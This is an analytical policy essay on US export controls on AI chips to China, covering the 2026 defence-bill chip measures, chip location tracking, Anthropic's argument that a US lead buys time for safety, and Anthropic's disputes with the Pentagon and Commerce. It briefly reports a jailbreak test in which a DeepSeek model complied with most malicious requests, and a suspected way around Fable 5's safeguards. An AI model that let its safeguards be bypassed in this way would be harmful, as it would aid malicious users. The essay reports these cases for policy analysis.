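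The figures in the 2025 paper support the hawks on this point. BIS had $55 million for export enforcement in 2024, while three smuggling cases alone made an estimated $140 million in profit. It had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, and reportedly two in-house Mandarin speakers. It relies on exporters to screen their buyers, but they face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so a company can reduce its risk of prosecution by not finding out where its chips go. Grunewald and Fist wanted Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million and to pay whistleblowers.

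However, weak enforcement in the past does not prove that strong enforcement would succeed. Grunewald and Fist cite the sanctions on Russia as a precedent, but chips kept reaching Russia through China and Central Asia even though Western governments made those sanctions a priority.

The price of smuggled chips would be a good test of enforcement. In 2024 they cost little more in China than legal chips did in the US, and buyers waited weeks rather than months. Smugglers who ran a serious risk of losing their shipments would charge more. If the US spends much more on enforcement and the premium stays small, the critics are probably right. If the premium and the delays grow, enforcement is working even if some chips still get through, because imperfect controls can still deny China a lot of compute.

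A reliable count of missing chips would be better still, and at the moment nobody has one.

### The three bills

By July 2026, lawmakers were trying to add three bills to the NDAA, the annual defence policy bill. Beijing denounced the bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The summary of the bills below is based on Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

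- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Tom Cotton introduced it in the Senate, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, is among its sponsors in the House.
- **The AI OVERWATCH Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access to chips in data centres abroad. Jim Banks leads it in the Senate, and Brian Mast has championed congressional review in the House.
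- **The MATCH Act** would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking tools by companies such as ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Allied governments would get 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

Elizabeth Warren supports all three.

The most contested part of the Chip Security Act, which is aimed at smuggling, is its tracking requirement. Companies could meet it through inspections, written attestations or, most strictly, signals from the chip itself. For example, a server in a known place could send the chip a message and time the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and so can't be in mainland China. A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, but it would then stop replying, and inspectors would know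 which owner to visit.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, though never in writing, that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment.

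On 30 November, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that companies outside the US that rent out its chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software to prove where the chips are. It also created a post for a compliance chief who will report to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*. The announcement makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Whether tracking can withstand determined tampering remains an open question, but its use by Nvidia's customers will provide some evidence.

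The AI OVERWATCH Act's ban would change little at first, because the administration already refuses to sell Blackwell chips to China. It would mainly stop the president from changing his mind, as he did on the H20 and the H200. The congressional review could be weak. Congress has long had a similar power over arms sales and has never stopped one by passing a resolution of disapproval, partly because the president can veto the resolution.

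The MATCH Act may matter most in the long run if David Feith is right that chipmaking tools are the most important issue. It would also cost allies the most, since ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Negotiators have already softened the bill. An earlier version would have banned companies from servicing restricted machines in China, while the current one would let them ask for American permission.

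### Opposition and the defence bill

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has argued that the government only needs to enforce existing rules. This is a reasonable position on smuggling, because smuggling is already a crime and a larger BIS budget might do as much as a new law. But better enforcement depends on knowing where the chips are, which is the purpose of tracking. Enforcement also cannot stop a Dutch company from making a legal sale.

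Others object to the method. Tiahrt (2026) argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that lawmakers should leave chip controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American AI chip industry. The Information Technology Industry Council, which Anthropic left in September 2026, lobbied against all three bills. Leaving was consistent with Anthropic's position but a little late, since the company had been paying dues to a group that was working against one of its main policies.

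In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defence bill. At the hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to oppose his bill, then asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

The scandal has weakened the opposition. On 10 November, lawmakers and advocates were already saying that it made the bills more likely to pass, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026). On 3 December, shortly before the hearing began, Scott agreed to put all three into the NDAA, which Politico called "a significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed, so his was the last approval the bills needed. Bloomberg reported that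 the text could come out within days.

As of 5 December 2026, none of the three is law. Both chambers still have to pass the final defence bill (the NDAA), and then Trump has to sign it or Congress has to override his veto. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century. Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

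## Whether a democratic lead makes AI safer

Most hawks want the US to stay ahead so that China doesn't gain the power that the best AI would bring. Anthropic wants that too, but it also thinks a country with a comfortable lead has more time to develop AI carefully. If that is right, chip controls that protect the US lead can also help make AI safer.

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei made an early case for a democratic lead in AI in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, partly by keeping chips and chipmaking tools from adversaries. The coalition would use AI to secure military superiority and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. Eventually, even its adversaries would be better off accepting this offer than competing. Amodei was writing about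 who should hold power, not how to keep the AI itself under control.

He made the safety argument in early 2025, when ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, asked him how somebody who worried about racing could favour export controls. A fuller version is in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May. Together they give four premises:

1. When rivals are neck and neck, companies release models sooner and test them less, and governments are afraid to regulate.
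2. A clear lead gives the country in front time to spend on safety.
3. Democracies would use that time better than China's government would, and would set better norms for everyone else.
4. Chip controls preserve the lead.

Amodei said that if the US were two years ahead, for example, it might spend six months making its own systems safe and still be ahead. He admitted that the plan "may be futile". He wanted export controls, rather than just a faster US effort, because they widen the lead by slowing down the other side, and hurrying would leave the US less time to be careful.

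The 2028 paper asks for a lead of 12 to 24 months, so that China would not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also supports safety talks with Chinese experts and expects them to go best when the US is far ahead.

The current lead is too short for the six-month pause in Amodei's example. Such a pause would leave a lead of three months at most by Chhabra's estimate, and would put China about three months ahead by Raschka's. Even a 12-month lead, the bottom of Anthropic's range, would shrink by half. These estimates are probably a bit too pessimistic, because Chinese labs that copy American models would have less to copy during a pause, and because a lot of safety work can be done while development continues.

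### What the hawks say about safety

People want democracies to lead in AI for at least three reasons. Some want the military and economic power that comes with the best AI. Some want democracies to set the norms for how the world uses it. Others want time to make AI safe. Anthropic gives all three reasons, but the hawks rarely mention the third, which is the only one that requires the leader to slow down.

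Pottinger's January 2026 testimony was about the military and commercial stakes of winning, and he never said that a lead would buy time for safety. His article with Amodei also left out the safety argument, although Amodei believed it and explained it to ChinaTalk soon afterwards. Perhaps Pottinger didn't agree with it, or perhaps they both thought it would not persuade the incoming Trump administration.

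Feith also cares about norms. He told senators in June 2026 that the contest was about whether AI would serve "systems that restrain power and protect human freedom" or systems that concentrate power. He called Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself, a warning about AI in cyberattacks, and he expects similar moments in biology, but the danger he had in mind was an adversary with these abilities. He argued that chip controls are compatible with light-touch domestic regulation and said that America should "innovate aggressively at home", which is close to the opposite of using a lead to be more cautious.

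The think tanks are closer to Anthropic. *As Trump Reshapes AI Policy* (Egan, Scharre and Chilukuri, 2025) urged the administration to set security standards for leading developers and data centres, and to refocus the AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, on the most serious national security risks instead of gutting it. IFP has called for a technical team inside the government's AI safety body. Security standards mainly prevent model theft, which protects the lead, but testing models for dangerous abilities is safety work. However, neither the paper's proposals nor IFP's depend on the US being ahead or call for it to slow down.

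Daniel Remler, also of CNAS, has written that the US should treat its safety dialogue with China as part of the competition. This fits Anthropic's view that the US should negotiate from strength.

The hawks accept the premise about chip controls, and many accept the one about norms, but they mostly leave out the two that connect a lead to safety. Those two could still be right, but Anthropic can't claim the hawks' support for them.

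### Would the leader slow down?

Anthropic's argument depends on the claim that a close race makes developers careless, but most of its evidence is about Chinese labs. As of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. A US government test found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These findings are good reasons not to want those labs in the lead, but they don't show that a close race causes carelessness.

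In his interview, Amodei said opponents of American AI legislation were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the US slowed down. He was talking about bills from the previous year or so, mostly before DeepSeek's R1, when the American lead looked more comfortable. Opponents made this argument in 2024 despite that lead, so they may still make it in 2028 even if the lead is bigger.

However far China falls behind, Anthropic will still have close American rivals in OpenAI and Google, and a company that pauses alone may lose its customers to the others. Amodei answers that one law can bind every Western company but not both the US and China. This is a good answer, but it makes the argument depend on a law that Congress has not passed. Without such a law, companies that slow down together take a legal risk. In September 2026, plaintiffs brought an antitrust suit accusing Anthropic,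 OpenAI, Google and others of doing so.

In 2026 the government came close to requiring some delay. In May, White House cyber officials drafted a plan for a compulsory 60-day government review of the most advanced models, followed by 75 days of release to a limited group of users. Together these periods total about four and a half months, not far from the six months in Amodei's example. The plan would also have let the government block a model it judged too dangerous.

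The White House did not adopt the plan as drafted. 李 writes in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* that Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal cited press reports that executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had objected to the draft. The White House then made the review voluntary. It also cut the testing period from 90 days to 30 after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI reportedly complained to Trump. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, also describes the final order of June 2026 as a voluntary 30-day vetting period.

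If those reports are right, Anthropic helped defeat the closest thing so far to its own plan. It may have objected to the design rather than the principle, since it says the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute, and the draft was not a statute. Still, the leading companies passed up a chance to use some of the lead for safety.

Trump rejected calls to slow down in September, arguing that whoever wins in AI wins everything. Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wrote to Amodei in October that dealing with the risks did not mean pausing or giving up America's lead. Both treat the lead as something to protect rather than as room to slow down. Some on the right disagree. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and a longtime China hawk, supported a slowdown, as did the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders.

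The best evidence for Anthropic's position is its own release of Mythos Preview in April 2026. It gave the model only to selected partners, who could use it to fix flaws in their software. Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025, so people far outside Anthropic benefited from its lead. Anthropic points out that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government would have had the first chance to use it against American infrastructure.

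But Anthropic restricted access to a model it had already built, which is different from slowing down development. Anthropic doesn't claim that its lead over China made the restriction possible. By June it had released a related model, Fable 5, to the public with safeguards. None of these cases shows a government or a developer slowing down because it was ahead.

A supporter could fairly reply that nobody has tested the theory, because the lead has never been as long as Anthropic wants. The claim that a longer lead would give time to make AI safer is therefore a prediction about how American companies and politicians would behave, and their behaviour in 2026 gives little reason to believe it.

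### Whether controls make the race worse

Chip controls could also make China race harder. In his January 2025 essay on DeepSeek, quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*, Amodei wrote that if China could not get millions of chips, the US and its allies might turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". He said he wanted to prevent China from gaining military dominance, not to deny it the benefits of AI in science and medicine. Chinese leaders have little reason to rely on that assurance. If they believe they are about to fall behind permanently, they have a strong motive to hurry and to skip safety work that would slow them down.

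The hawks reply that Beijing was already racing. Feith notes that China's drive for self-reliance long predates the chip controls, and traces it to the Communist Party's strategy and its fear of depending on foreigners. On this view, controls take away much of China's ability to race while adding little to its desire to. This is fairly convincing about Chinese spending on chips, but less so about Chinese willingness to cooperate on safety, since a country can withdraw cooperation without losing anything.

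Anthropic's claim that talks go best from a large lead is weaker still. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, American officials had already tried to discuss AI safety with China and had found little interest, at a time when the US looked further ahead than it does now. The country that is behind may see any agreement as a way to keep it there, and the leader may see no need for one. The US and the Soviet Union reached agreements both with and without a large American lead. The US was far ahead in nuclear weapons when they agreed to limit testing in 1963, and roughly level when they first limited their missiles in 1972.

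Amodei seems to think evidence of AI's danger matters more than the size of the lead. He said two competing superpowers would agree to pause only if they saw a truly convincing demonstration that AI threatened civilization, and he told people who want a pause that producing this evidence should be their first task. Without it, he thought treaties might make things 10% safer, which he considered worthwhile.

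### How soon powerful AI arrives

A one-year lead is worth much more if AI is about to change the balance of power than if it improves slowly for decades. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) treats the pace of AI progress as the main question about chip controls. It builds on a Foreign Affairs article by Tal Feldman and Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. They argued that the right policy depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all mental work) or reaching a plateau. Delaying China by a few years could decide who gets superintelligence first if it is close, but otherwise controls mostly cost American companies their sales in China and leave the market to Chinese chips.

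The reasoning is sound, but Brookings was wrong to conclude in February 2026 that progress had hit a wall. Anthropic released Mythos Preview less than two months later, and progress has remained fast. By the same reasoning, the case for tight controls is now stronger than it was in February.

Fast progress makes each month of lead more valuable, but it also leaves less time to build a lead. Anthropic wants to extend the lead from a few months to 12 to 24 months by 2028, and controls on chipmaking tools in particular take years to have their full effect. The temptation to keep going is also stronger when the prize looks close.

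### The Pentagon dispute

Agreement on chips did little to help Anthropic in its other conflicts in 2026. On 10 February, Warren met Amodei and then announced a bill with Jim Banks to ban sales of some AI chips to China, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026). On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the US had traditionally given only to foreign companies suspected of espionage.

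Rosen (2026) explains in *Expert Comment* that Anthropic had refused a contract clause letting the military use its models for "all lawful purposes". It wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The label bars the company from military contracts, and Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business. On 25 September an appeals court upheld the label 2–1, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted Hegseth's argument that a model with too many restrictions might shut down during an important operation.

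Brian Mast gave the clearest reaction of any leading chip hawk. He told NOTUS, in *Republicans Want to Protect the AI Industry as the Pentagon Cracks Down*, that he wanted American companies "from Nvidia to Anthropic" available to the country and did not want to lose any capability. He defended Anthropic's usefulness but took no position on the limits it wanted. Roger Wicker, the Republican who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, was less supportive. Axios' *Congress rips Pentagon over "sophomoric" Anthropic fight* (2026) reported that he said, before the Pentagon acted, that "there are other sources" if Anthropic would not go along.

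Others defended the limits. Senator Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, called them "commonsense policies" and added that punishing Anthropic would make it harder to win the AI race (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute*, 2026). Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, where Pottinger works, signed a letter that made both points. The letter asks Congress to write rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons (Foundation for American Innovation, *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic*, 2026). Neither Pottinger nor anyone from CNAS or IFP signed it. This proves little, especially for CNAS, whose chief executive has formal roles at Anthropic and so a good reason to stay out.

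The dispute complicates the premise that democracies would set better norms. The US government, which would hold the lead, punished Anthropic for refusing two uses of AI that the company considers dangerous to democracy. ChinaTalk found that Chinese audiences thought American talk of democratic AI under Trump was more about competitive advantage than principle. But Anthropic could sue the government, one of three judges sided with it, and senators publicly criticized the Pentagon. A Chinese company in the same position could expect none of that. It is therefore still plausible that democracies would set better norms than China, but Anthropic has no assurance that Washington would choose the norms it wants.

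### The June controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the day after Feith's testimony, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. It barred all foreign nationals, wherever they lived and including the company's own employees, from accessing two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic had to switch off both models for all customers. Lawfare, a national security law publication, notes that the US had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

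Officials believed somebody had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the evidence as a narrow technique that exposed a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. A White House official said the order to suspend access was a last resort after "begging them for hours to work with us", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. Commerce lifted the order on 30 June after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

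People's views on chips did not predict their views on the order. David Sacks, who wants to sell more chips to China, supported it. So did Jacob Helberg, the State Department official behind Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains. He said the order was meant to keep infrastructure safe, according to The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026). Warren asked why Anthropic needed export controls but the chips that would let China "build their own version of Anthropic" did not. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Commerce what legal authority it had used and whether it had tested other companies' models by the same standard. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), contains no objection to chip controls.

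Warren probably comes closest to Anthropic's overall stated position because she wants both tight chip controls and binding government oversight of AI models. However, she is one of the least hawkish supporters of the controls.

The administration may use this power again. In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, according to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026). Jacobin's *The New Cold War Will Be Powered by AI* (2026) finds some irony in this, because Anthropic has long urged Washington to treat trade policy as a matter of national security. The irony is real, but Anthropic had asked for limits on chips for China and a fair statutory process for blocking unsafe models, and the June order was neither of these.
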